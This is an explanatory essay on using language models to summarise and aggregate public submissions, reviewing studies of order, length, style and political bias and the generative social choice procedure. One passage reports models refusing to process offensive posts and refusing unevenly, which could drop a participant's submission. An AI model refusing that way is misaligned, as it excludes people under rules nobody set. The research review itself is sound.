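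In live consultations, the tool's first list contained 90% of the main themes and 90% of the golden insights that reviewers finally approved. But the reviewers started from the tool's list, which may have influenced what they noticed. The evaluation gives no blind result for golden insights, so it is only weak evidence about the views most likely to go missing. It found no systematic difference in accuracy between demographic groups.

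Which views appear also depends on the model. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. All four identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with an average accuracy of 93% to 96%. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro divided the comments into about 235 themes on average, while Llama 3.3 found 162 and Mistral Medium 137, a difference that a test of support and opposition alone would miss. A small grocer's complaint about the cost of refrigeration could be its own theme in one model's output and be grouped under a broader theme, "economic impact", in another's.

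One remedy is to estimate how common each opinion is before writing the summary. *REFER* (2025) describes a system that uses one model prompt for the estimate and another for the summary, then further prompts to compare the draft with the estimated frequencies and revise it. This makes proportionality an explicit goal, although a model still determines which submissions express the same opinion.

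A summary can also link each claim to the submissions behind it. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested a tool that summarises comments from council meetings and cites the originals. Among 72 participants in Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who felt their voice was heard in local government rose from 28% to 46% after they used it. Their belief that public comments influence council decisions did not increase. Readers can use the citations to check the views a summary includes, but somebody still has to read the uncited submissions to find the views it leaves out.

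## Do the order, length and style of submissions change the result?

Anonymity requires that the result not depend on who submitted what or in which order. Ballots meet this requirement easily, because votes add up to the same total in any order and a shaky cross counts as much as a neat one. A language model instead receives the submissions as one long text, in which one submission has to come first and some are longer or better written than others.

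Suppose two of the fifteen people want the assistant to refuse questions about medicine doses. One writes, "It should refuse, because people could get hurt." The other makes the same point in three confident paragraphs. If swapping these two submissions in the prompt changes the collective statement more than rerunning the original prompt does, the configuration violates anonymity.

Suppose two people submit the same view, one in three paragraphs and the other more briefly. If the model gives more weight to the longer submission, its author has more influence. This doesn't violate anonymity in the formal sense, because the result would be the same if the two people had swapped texts. But participants would probably expect a stronger condition, that submissions with the same content have the same effect however their authors worded them.

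### Who gets lost in a long debate

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) examines how five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 politicians from seven party groups. The five models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models in 2025; Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller commercial model; and Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which were small open-weight models.

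Ordinary measures of summary quality can fail to detect that a summary has left out a speaker. In the researchers' toy example, John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. A standard similarity score gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions, but 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore scored each speaker separately. Another model, Qwen3, read only the summary and listed what the summary attributed to each speaker, and software compared each list with that speaker's original speech. Three experts checked 30 of these lists and judged 96% accurate. The new method ranked the toy summaries correctly, but by a small margin, with the paraphrase scoring 0.56 and the swapped version 0.50.

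The score combines recall and precision. Recall is how much of a speech appears in the summary under the speaker's name, so it falls when the summary leaves somebody out. Precision is how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker is supported by their speech, so it falls when the summary gives somebody a position they didn't take.

The next table shows combined scores for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate, calculated from the published regression coefficients. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

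| Model | One pass: start | Middle | End | In stages: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the models summarised a whole debate in one pass, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many people in the middle. Order affected GPT-5 the least.

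The researchers kept the speeches in their original order, so early speakers might have scored well because they had more important things to say. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same debates produced an advantage for early speakers in some models and for late speakers in others.

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers, the simplest remedy, had no significant effect on the order bias in any of them, and GPT-5's scores fell.

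Summarising in stages reduced the order effect in all five models, partly by lowering the scores of the speakers who had been favoured. Each model first summarised every speech separately under fixed headings, including issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined the summaries under each heading and merged the results into the final text. A shorter version, which went straight from the speech summaries to the final text, had no significant effect on the Claude models' order bias and increased the late speakers' advantage in Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

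### Language and party

Cunningham and colleagues also produced English summaries from both the original multilingual transcript of each debate and the Parliament's official English translation. They grouped the languages by number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much text in each language the models had trained on. Speakers of languages with fewer articles tended to score lower. For speeches in the middle of a debate, the Claude models showed a clear penalty for languages other than English, and working in stages did little to reduce it. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 represented these speeches too poorly for any language gap to be visible.

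The official translations didn't close the gap, as they should have if the models simply read some languages less well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations had already lost some of the content, because the Parliament often translates through a third language. The measurement may also explain part of the gap, because the software always compared summaries with the speech in its original language and is less reliable for less common languages. The order effect was larger than any language effect.

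Differences can also arise within English. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a small Qwen model summarized people's life stories. Its summaries were less close in meaning to Black men's accounts than to those of other groups, although they reused the speakers' words at similar rates across groups.

After adjusting for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues also found that the Claude models represented politicians from left-of-centre parties better than others. Phi-4 showed the same pattern, but only when it worked in stages, because its one-pass summaries left out too many people for a party gap to be visible. The advantage arose mainly because the summaries included more of what left-of-centre politicians said.

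Differences in misattribution are harder to judge because the researchers gave a perfect precision score to anyone the summary left out. The party gap could come from the models' political leanings or from differences in the speeches. The published party analysis adjusts for when politicians spoke, but not for how long they spoke or on what subject.

### Why another study found no order effect

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study that introduced DeliberationBank, reports no meaningful sensitivity to order in its appendix, although its introduction lists order bias among the problems it identifies. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-30B summarise the first 500 comments, and then all 1,000, on each of two questions (tariffs and AI). They used their trained judge to score how well the summaries represented the comments at each position in the list. The scores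 rose and fell with no clear trend.

A stronger test would move the same comment to different positions, and the appendix doesn't describe one. The judge's errors could also have hidden a small effect. But the result may well be right, and it doesn't have to conflict with the parliamentary study.

The studies gave the models different material to summarise. A parliamentary debate had about 25 speeches on average, each with several points, while DeliberationBank had hundreds of short comments, many of which repeated each other. The studies also measured success differently. A politician's score was low if the summary made their point but credited somebody else, while a DeliberationBank participant could score well if the summary included the same view from another person's comment.

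Suppose a model ignored the middle third of a shuffled list of comments. A view held by only one person would have a one-in-three chance of disappearing. If three people held it, the chance would be about 4%, and if thirty did, it would be practically zero. People with rare views would therefore lose out, while most participants would notice nothing and the average score would barely change.

An older experiment suggests that models represent groups less evenly when each group's submissions are listed together. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) gave seven models sets of 90 tweets to summarize, with 30 from each of three dialect groups. When the tweets were in mixed order, the models showed no notable preference for any part of the list. When the tweets were grouped by dialect, the group that came first usually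 gained representation. The average gap between the best- and worst-represented groups was 0.04 with mixed tweets and between 0.09 and 0.14 with grouped ones. Claude 3 Opus was barely affected, with a gap of 0.05 or 0.06 in every order.

Real submissions often arrive in batches, for example when a campaign asks its members to respond on the same day. An organiser who pastes them into a prompt in order of arrival may recreate the grouped condition by accident.

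### What happens when the same texts change places

Ma (2025) directly tested the effect of order in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*. Ma collected 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, matched for length, with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every set in all six possible orders and was instructed to represent all sides fairly.

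The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, and it made no difference whether an article came second or third. Position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in this measure. It had no significant effect on the other two measures, shared wording and factual support. So the first article probably had some extra influence, but a reader might not have noticed it.

Other studies disagree about which positions have an advantage. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), two open models answered questions using up to six pieces of evidence. When the evidence contained conflicting perspectives, the first piece had nearly half of the influence, even after shuffling. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) gives an example in which a summarising model did better when the most accurate contributions came last,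 which suggests that later contributions had more weight. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) found that models drew evenly on shuffled documents.

A model's order bias can change direction between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured early speakers in the parliamentary summaries. But when it compared pairs of summaries in both orders for *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either position. Order bias matters for any process in which a model compares draft statements two at a time.

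Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may be less affected by the order of submissions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models have low position bias, and that more reasoning reduces it further. An organiser would still need to test the setup they plan to use.

Putting the submissions in random order restores anonymity in one sense, because everyone then has the same chance of getting a good position. But each run still gives some people better positions than others. An organiser could repeat the process with several random orders and compare the resulting statements. If a view appears in only some of them, its inclusion depends on chance.

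### Longer and more confident submissions

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer arguments have more influence. A deciding model received a question and the answers and arguments of five other models. The researchers secretly told one of the five to argue for a wrong answer, and varied its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. They also shuffled the arguments so that their order wouldn't affect the result.

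On most tasks, the deciding model became less accurate as the wrong argument grew longer. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by three to four percentage points on questions about social stereotypes. The larger Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about ten points on the stereotype questions that contained enough information to answer, but hardly changed on the rest. Both models are old and small by current standards.

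Style had less consistent effects. When three of the five models argued for a wrong answer, telling them to emphasise their expertise or use formal logic made Qwen2.5 14B less accurate on academic questions. Emotional language also reduced its accuracy on ambiguous questions about stereotypes. None of these styles made Qwen2.5 7B less accurate overall, and some made it slightly more accurate.

These questions had right answers, so a fall in accuracy was a fault. Disputes over norms usually have no agreed answer, and a model that moves towards a longer submission may be responding to a good reason in it. Three paragraphs can contain more reasons than one sentence, and the experiment didn't separate length from content. The deciding model also had a different job from a model that aggregates views. Ko and colleagues count it as a failure when the model follows a wrong majority, but an aggregating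 model is supposed to take account of how many people hold each view.

A direct test would be to lengthen one participant's submission without adding content and check whether the collective statement moves towards it. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest evidence on wording comes from models that judge one text at a time.

In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 research papers in more confident and more hesitant language while keeping the scientific content the same. Six other models reviewed both versions. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the hesitant one, with ratios ranging from 1.3 to 1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hesitant one. It made no significant difference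 whether the English resembled a native or non-native speaker's.

Most of this effect seems to come from hedging. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hesitant versions significantly lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher.

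In a dispute over norms, a person who writes "I suppose it should refuse" may care less than one who writes "It must refuse". The additive rule would then give the first person's preference less weight, while majority rule would count both equally. But some people hedge out of politeness or habit, so a model that treats hedging as weak support will underestimate how much they care.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested a wider range of styles on complaints about US financial companies. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social status, and were told to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the person should receive money, some other remedy or nothing.

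On 1,000 new complaints, styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-status people did slightly better, but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded half a percentage point. Changes to relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as style. Even so, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had changed a fact by mistake, but decisions still differed among the rewrites that passed a check for such changes.

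Style therefore did little to favour one group over another, but it could still change an individual's result. If the same happens when a model reads submissions about norms, many of the errors may cancel out for a view that hundreds of people hold, but they would not for a view that appears only once.

Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-status gap by 87%. But it reversed two of the gaps in another system, and it did not make individual decisions more stable.

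### Who gains, and when they should

If length, confidence or polish gives a submission more weight, practised writers will gain influence, and so will organisations that can pay for them. Spangher and colleagues found that, in their data on US federal rulemaking, law firms made legal points in 67% of their claims and industry made economic points in 63%. Government agencies have to deal with both legal and economic arguments. Individuals' comments are spread over many more concerns, so they are harder to answer as a group.

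People who use AI to write their submissions may gain influence over the result. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI-written answers to a survey question about drones and privacy had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for human answers. If a fifth of participants used AI and everyone matched these medians, that fifth would supply half of all theme mentions. A model that gave themes space according to how often they came up would then overrepresent the AI users.

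The extra themes in AI-written answers might not be the participant's own. Requests for data deletion appeared in 29.6% of human-written answers but 11.1% of AI-written ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with AI contained half as many pronouns as those people wrote themselves, with less first-person experience and more impersonal argument. Using AI could therefore give a participant's submission more influence while making it represent them less well.

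Some submissions may deserve more influence than others, however. Under US law, the public can submit "data, views, or arguments" on proposed rules, and agencies must respond to the significant ones. A pharmacist who explains that a common drug becomes dangerous at twice the usual dose gives the group information it wouldn't get from fifty submissions that ask for refusal without giving a reason. Individuals as well as organisations can supply such knowledge. Spangher and colleagues classed nearly one in ten comments from individuals as technical. These contributions could be overlooked if every submission were given the same space.

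This argument justifies giving more weight to good reasons, but not to length or polish. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) argues that when different social groups write posts of similar quality, their opinions should have an equal opportunity to appear in the summary. By that standard, an organiser who lets some submissions count for more should be able to show that those submissions are better.

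A model can judge papers well on average and still favour the more confidently worded of two papers with the same content. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the original research papers agreed with human reviewers' scores slightly more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.88 against 0.84), yet it also had the strongest preference for confident wording of the models tested.

An organiser can partly avoid the problem by separating reasons from votes. A good reason needs to appear only once, whoever gives it, and people can then decide how much it matters. In the Habermas Machine, for example, a well-written opinion could influence the drafts, but its author still had only one ballot when the group ranked them.

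## Do the model's own political and moral leanings enter the result?

A chatbot that leans to one side when asked its opinion on abortion or taxes won't necessarily lean when an organiser asks it to report what fifteen other people think. People often confuse the two, but only a lean in the report would violate neutrality, the requirement that a rule favour no option in advance. A model that argues for refusing questions about medicine doses could still accurately summarise the views of a group that wants full answers.

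### Leanings in models' own answers

Many studies have found that chatbots lean left. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, gave chatbots political questionnaires, classified their policy recommendations, compared their wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and rated how warmly they wrote about politicians. On average, the chatbots leaned left on all four measures. Base models, which haven't had the training that turns them into assistants, leaned left less strongly. All the models in the study are now old.

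In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by asking 7,434 Americans to rate the models' answers to questions on 20 controversial issues. Participants gave their own position on each issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows average approval, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
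|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Every model except Grok did clearly better with liberals. But the direction varied by issue, and on school vouchers most models did better with conservatives. GPT's gap almost disappeared when the prompt asked for a paragraph from each side.

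Other studies suggest that the lean depends on how researchers measure it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire, but that nine leading models clustered near the centre when asked to vote in 48 real referendums. A model's questionnaire score did not predict its votes. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, and rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. If this tendency to vote no carried over to combining people's views, it would favour existing norms.

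The wording of a question also matters. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six models wrote about 107 Swedish political proposals, and no model was mostly against any of them. *MillStone* (2025) reports a similar lean towards the "pro" side. Agreeing with a proposal is neither left nor right in itself, and the choice of proposals may explain part of the pattern. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model changed its stance at least once when the researchers paraphrased a question.

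A moderate average can also hide strong positions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Most models looked moderate overall because they took strongly liberal positions on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others. An organiser whose process covers only one topic can't rely on them to cancel out.

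Aldahoul and colleagues also object to the term "political bias" because it implies a departure from neutrality, which they say has no clear definition. Stray and colleagues propose a definition. They exclude any answer if another answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The most neutral of the remaining answers is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

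This dispute matters less for aggregation, because the statement can be checked against the submissions. If twelve of fifteen people want full answers about doses, a statement that recommends refusals misreports the group, wherever the political centre lies. A statement that gives both sides equal weight also misreports it, because three people then count as much as twelve. A model trained to be even-handed might therefore make a divided group sound more evenly split than it is.

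### Does a left lean follow from alignment?

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that alignment, meaning training models to be harmless, helpful and honest, inevitably makes them lean left. Harmlessness in practice means discouraging hate speech and exclusion, which is also a progressive aim. Developers put less emphasis on loyalty, authority and sanctity, which tend to matter more to conservatives. Honesty means accepting the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat this lean as a defect are arguing against alignment itself.

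This may well explain some of the lean, but "inevitable" is too strong. Liberals and conservatives approved of GPT's two-sided answers almost equally, and nothing suggests that those answers were harmful or dishonest. Accepting that the climate is warming also doesn't settle whether to tax carbon. Even if the argument is right about a model's own opinions, it doesn't justify a lean when the model combines other people's views. An honest summary reports what participants said, so a summary of a conservative group's views would be conservative.

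### Leanings in reports of other people's views

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (April 2026) tested whether 13 open models from three families treat balanced sources evenly. Each model summarised sets of news articles with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A classifier then estimated how much of each summary leaned left, centre or right. The researchers defined an unbiased summary as one third left, one third centre and one third right. The table gives four of the results.

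| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% |

Every model family produced too little centrist content, with shares from 4% to 22%. Llama models, most Gemma models and the largest Qwen model leaned right, while the smallest Qwen model leaned left. Only three of the 13 models produced more left-leaning than right-leaning content. Rozado had found that earlier Llama 3 chatbots leaned left in their own answers, so a model's opinions may not reliably predict the lean of its summaries. However, the two studies used different model versions and measures.

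The shortage of centrist content may come partly from the classifier. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi compared the summaries with an even three-way split, not with the classifier's results for the original articles. If the classifier rarely labels any news text as centrist, even a faithful summary would seem to lack centrist content. This is less likely to explain the differences between model families, because all the models summarised the same articles.

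News articles also differ from citizens' submissions. The study labelled each article by its publisher's reputation, and a centrist outlet may report events without taking a position. A person who wants the assistant to answer with cautions has a position, which a model might recognise more easily. The result is therefore a reason to check whether summaries neglect people with middle views, but it doesn't show that they do.

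*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that models can also make news more neutral when they summarize single articles. Among right-leaning articles, 62% of those in left-leaning outlets received a more neutral summary, compared with 27% of those in centrist outlets. For left-leaning articles, the figures were 45% in right-leaning outlets and 41% in centrist ones. This doesn't contradict the April study, because toning down one article is a different task from combining several. Toning down could still cause problems in aggregation, since a participant with a strong view may not want a milder version of it in the collective statement.

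*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model's own leaning affects how it restates other people's views. The researchers gave nine models short texts that people had written on contested subjects, such as feminism, abortion and gun control, and asked them to turn each text into a social media post, or improve an existing post, while preserving its voice and meaning. Software scored the original and the new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

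The models shifted opinions in consistent directions. Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. Across models and topics, the shifts correlated moderately with the opinions the models expressed when asked directly (*r* = 0.41, or about 17% of the variation). On atheism, however, the models wrote favourably themselves but made other people's posts less favourable. When the researchers added political viewpoints to the models' instructions, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. This suggests that a leaning can cause such shifts.

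A model that combines many people's views must also decide how much weight to give each person, which it doesn't have to do when it edits a single post. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite earlier evidence of bias when models summarise diverse opinions. In the European Parliament study, Claude models covered left-of-centre politicians more fully, which may be another example of such bias.

### What the Habermas Machine test found

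The Habermas Machine study includes a test on collective statements themselves. In its virtual citizens' assembly, many separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion sometimes moved the same way across groups. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison, from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride. A left lean in the model might explain the changes on prisons and asylum, but it is unlikely to explain the change on national pride.

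Tessler and colleagues calculated how often each group's statements fell on the "agree" side of its median opinion. They then checked whether groups that saw more of these statements moved further towards agreeing. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), and they concluded that bias in the model had not driven the changes in opinion.

That result is weak evidence about whether the statements were tilted, because it concerns only whether a tilt changed people's minds. A statement can misrepresent a group's views without persuading anyone in the group, and an organiser who acts on it will still do the wrong thing.

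They also found that 96% of the statements fell within the range of their group's opinions, but a statement within that range can still be far from what most of the group thinks.

### Phantom voters

A model's own leaning could affect the result much as fixed ballots do in voting rules that the economist Hervé Moulin described in 1980. These rules add fixed ballots, now called phantom voters, to the real ones and then take the median, the middle value when all the ballots are in order. Nobody has shown that language models work this way.

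Suppose five participants rate how freely the assistant should discuss medicine doses, from 0 (always refuse) to 10 (always answer fully). A model that leans cautious acts as if extra participants had answered 3.

| Phantom ballots | All ballots in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 |
| Two at 3 | 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6 |
| Four at 3 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 |

With four phantom ballots, the result is stricter than four of the five people wanted. It still lies between 2 and 9, so checking that the statement stays within the group's range would miss the problem. In Moulin's rules, the phantom ballots are fixed and can be public, so an organiser could use them openly to give a cautious default some weight. With a language model, nobody knows how many phantom ballots there are or where they lie.

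Tsirtsis and colleagues use a different model, in which the AI shifts each opinion a little towards a fixed point:

*new opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × ν*

Here *ν* (the Greek letter nu) is the point that the AI treats as neutral, and *m* is the share of the original opinion that remains. If *m* is 0.9 and *ν* is 3, a participant's 7 becomes 6.6. The paper compares the effect to that of an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone.

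### When leakage should be largest

These two models make different predictions about large groups. With 500 people in the same proportions as the five above, two phantom ballots at 3 would leave the median at 7. But if the AI shifts every submission, the average would fall from 6.4 to about 6.1 whether there were 5 participants or 500. An organiser therefore can't assume that a large consultation will outweigh the AI's leaning. Researchers could find out which model fits better by repeating a test with groups of different sizes.

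Evenly split groups should be especially vulnerable to the model's leanings. If three people choose 1 and three choose 9, a single phantom ballot at 3 becomes the median, so the result is 3. If all six people choose 7 or 8, the same ballot can't move the result below 7.

Vague submissions should also make it easier for the model's own leanings to affect the result. If someone writes only that the assistant "should be sensible about doses", the model has to guess what that means. Models also guessed when Hosseini and colleagues gave them incomplete rankings. Letting them answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give that answer when it had enough information. Vague instructions can cause the same problem as vague submissions, which OpenAI acknowledged about its Model Spec Ranker.

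A small shift could grow over several rounds. In the mathematical model used by Tsirtsis and colleagues, people read each other's AI-altered opinions and adjust their own, which the AI then alters too. A process that shows participants a draft and asks for new comments has a similar loop, but participants can also use their comments to correct the draft, which might reduce the shift.

In a system such as the Habermas Machine, a model's political or moral leanings could affect both the drafts and the predictions of how people would rank them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes. This would address errors in the predictions but not views missing from the drafts.

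### A mirror-image test

Researchers can test neutrality directly by swapping two options in every submission and checking whether they also swap in the result. For example, they could give a model ten submissions in favour of full answers about doses and five in favour of refusals, then run it again with ten in favour of refusals and five in favour of full answers.

Suppose they score each collective statement from −5 (refuse) to +5 (answer fully). Call the original score *s* and the score for the reversed group *s′*. With no leaning, *s′* should equal −*s*. Two simple formulas separate the model's tilt from its response to the participants:

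*tilt = (s + s′) / 2*

*response = (s − s′) / 2*

If the scores are +3 and −1, the tilt is +1 and the response is 2. The model followed the majority both times but went further when the majority wanted full answers. The response matters as much as the tilt, because a model that always writes "both sides have a point" might score 0 each time and so show no tilt, even though it ignores the participants completely.

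*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to models' own writing. The researchers gave models matching requests about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had another model judge whether the framing was equally fair to both. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for consistency, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41% and Grok 4.1 Fast 47%. The researchers also scored helpfulness, because a model can look consistent by being equally evasive about everything. Training a small Qwen model for both consistency and helpfulness raised its consistency from 21% to 62%. Developers can therefore probably reduce this kind of uneven treatment, but the study did not test models on combining people's views.

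A test on aggregation would need some controls:

- **Bare preferences.** Real arguments rarely have exact opposites, and one side may have better reasons. The first version should use submissions that state a preference and nothing else. If the tilt appears there, better arguments can't explain it.
- **Reversed questions.** Half the runs should ask whether the assistant should answer, and half whether it should refuse. Otherwise a model that tends to agree with proposals would seem to favour full answers.
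- **Repeated runs in shuffled order.** Chance and position can both change a statement.
- **Human scoring.** People who don't know which group produced a statement should score at least some of them, in case a scoring model has the same leaning.

The test would reveal a tilt but not its cause. To show that the model's own opinions caused it, researchers would also need to ask each model for its opinion and check whether models with different opinions tilt in different directions. The prompt can also cause a tilt. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to explain posts, and traced a tilt against abortion to one of X's guidelines.

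### Deliberate limits

An organiser may have good reasons not to treat every view neutrally. Suppose one participant proposes that the assistant refuse to discuss doses with immigrants. The organiser can reasonably exclude that proposal, even if it is popular, because a collective statement represents the whole group, including any immigrants in it. The Habermas Machine had no such filter. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that harmful opinions could lead it to produce a harmful statement, and vetted the questions beforehand to reduce the risk.

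A limit of this kind differs from leakage because someone has chosen it and can defend it. The organiser can set the criteria in advance, as Collective Constitutional AI did, publish them before anyone takes part, and report how many proposals they excluded. Participants can then object to the criteria or to a particular decision, and they still choose between the permitted options. But if the model makes support for full answers sound weaker, it changes that choice, and participants may never find out.

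The distinction is harder to keep when a model applies the limit. In the editing experiments, models sometimes refused to work on offensive posts, and Tsirtsis and colleagues left those cases out. In a real consultation, such a refusal could remove someone's submission under a rule the organiser never adopted.

A model can also apply a sensible rule unevenly. In an example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a strong critique of Christianity but refused to write "a blanket attack" on Islam, and offered to criticise specific doctrines and practices instead. An organiser can check a filter for this by submitting versions of a proposal that differ only in the group they target.

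## Can fair representation be guaranteed when a model writes the options?

The mirror-image test can reveal bias in a model's output, but a model that passes it could still treat the next group unfairly. Theorists can prove that an ordinary voting rule will meet a given condition for every possible set of votes. Nobody can prove this for a language model that receives fifteen paragraphs and an instruction to be fair. Fish and colleagues proposed a partial solution called generative social choice. They give the model two narrow tasks, prove what follows if it does both perfectly, and then measure how well it does them.

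### Two tasks for the model

Suppose an organiser wants a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a group. This resembles electing a committee, except that the candidates are all the statements anybody could write on the subject. Nobody can list them all, so the procedure accesses them through two kinds of request to the model.

In a discriminative query, the model receives a person's submission and a statement, and predicts how highly that person would rate the statement.

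In a generative query, the model receives the submissions of a set of people and a number *r*. It must write the statement whose *r*th-highest rating within the set is as high as possible. Suppose the set has fifteen people. If *r* is 15, the model has to maximize the lowest rating, so it looks for a statement that nobody much dislikes. If *r* is 1, it can write for one person and ignore the rest. If *r* is 5, it has to find five people who could agree and write a statement that the least enthusiastic of them will rate as highly as possible.

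### When a group is owed a statement

Fish and colleagues' condition for a fair slate is balanced justified representation. Suppose *n* people need a slate of *k* statements, and *u<sub>i</sub>(a)* is person *i*'s rating of statement *a*. The slate meets the condition if the organiser can assign each person to one statement on it, with *n/k* people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group *S*, statement *a* and rating level *θ* satisfy all of the following:

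1. *S* has at least *n/k* members.
2. Every member of *S* would rate *a* at *θ* or higher.
3. Every member of *S* rates their assigned statement below *θ*.

The statement *a* can be any statement at all, including one that nobody has written yet.

In the medicine example, the slate has three statements for fifteen people, so any five people with enough in common deserve a statement. Suppose that everyone rates their first choice 6, their second 3 and their last 0. The five people who want refusals would all rate "refuse" at 6. If none of them rates any statement on the slate at 6, all five fall below *θ* = 6 however the organiser assigns them, and the slate fails. The four people who put cautions first are one short of five, so they aren't owed a statement on their own.

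The condition is called "balanced" because each statement must represent the same number of people. Suppose ten people want cautions and five want refusals, and the slate has one statement recommending cautions and two recommending refusals. The slate satisfies an older condition, justified representation, because everyone can find a statement they like, even though a third of the people get two thirds of the statements. Under the balanced version, the statement recommending cautions can represent only five of its ten supporters. The other five must be assigned to refusals, and they are numerous enough to object.

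The condition is weak because a group has no complaint once a single member reaches the level *θ*. A natural stronger version would let a group object whenever all its members prefer some other statement to the ones they were assigned. But Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no slate can meet it. In their example, three statements must represent six people, so any two people can deserve one. The six form two trios with no interest in each other's statements, so one trio can get at most one statement that it cares about. Within each trio, preferences run in a circle, much as in Condorcet's paradox. Whichever statement the trio gets, two of its members would both prefer the same other statement.

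### How the procedure works

The procedure that meets the condition is short. For fifteen people and three statements, it goes as follows:

1. Put everyone in a pool.
2. Ask the model to write the statement whose fifth-highest rating in the pool is as high as possible, and add it to the slate.
3. Ask the model to predict how each person in the pool would rate that statement. Assign the five people with the highest predictions to it and remove them from the pool.
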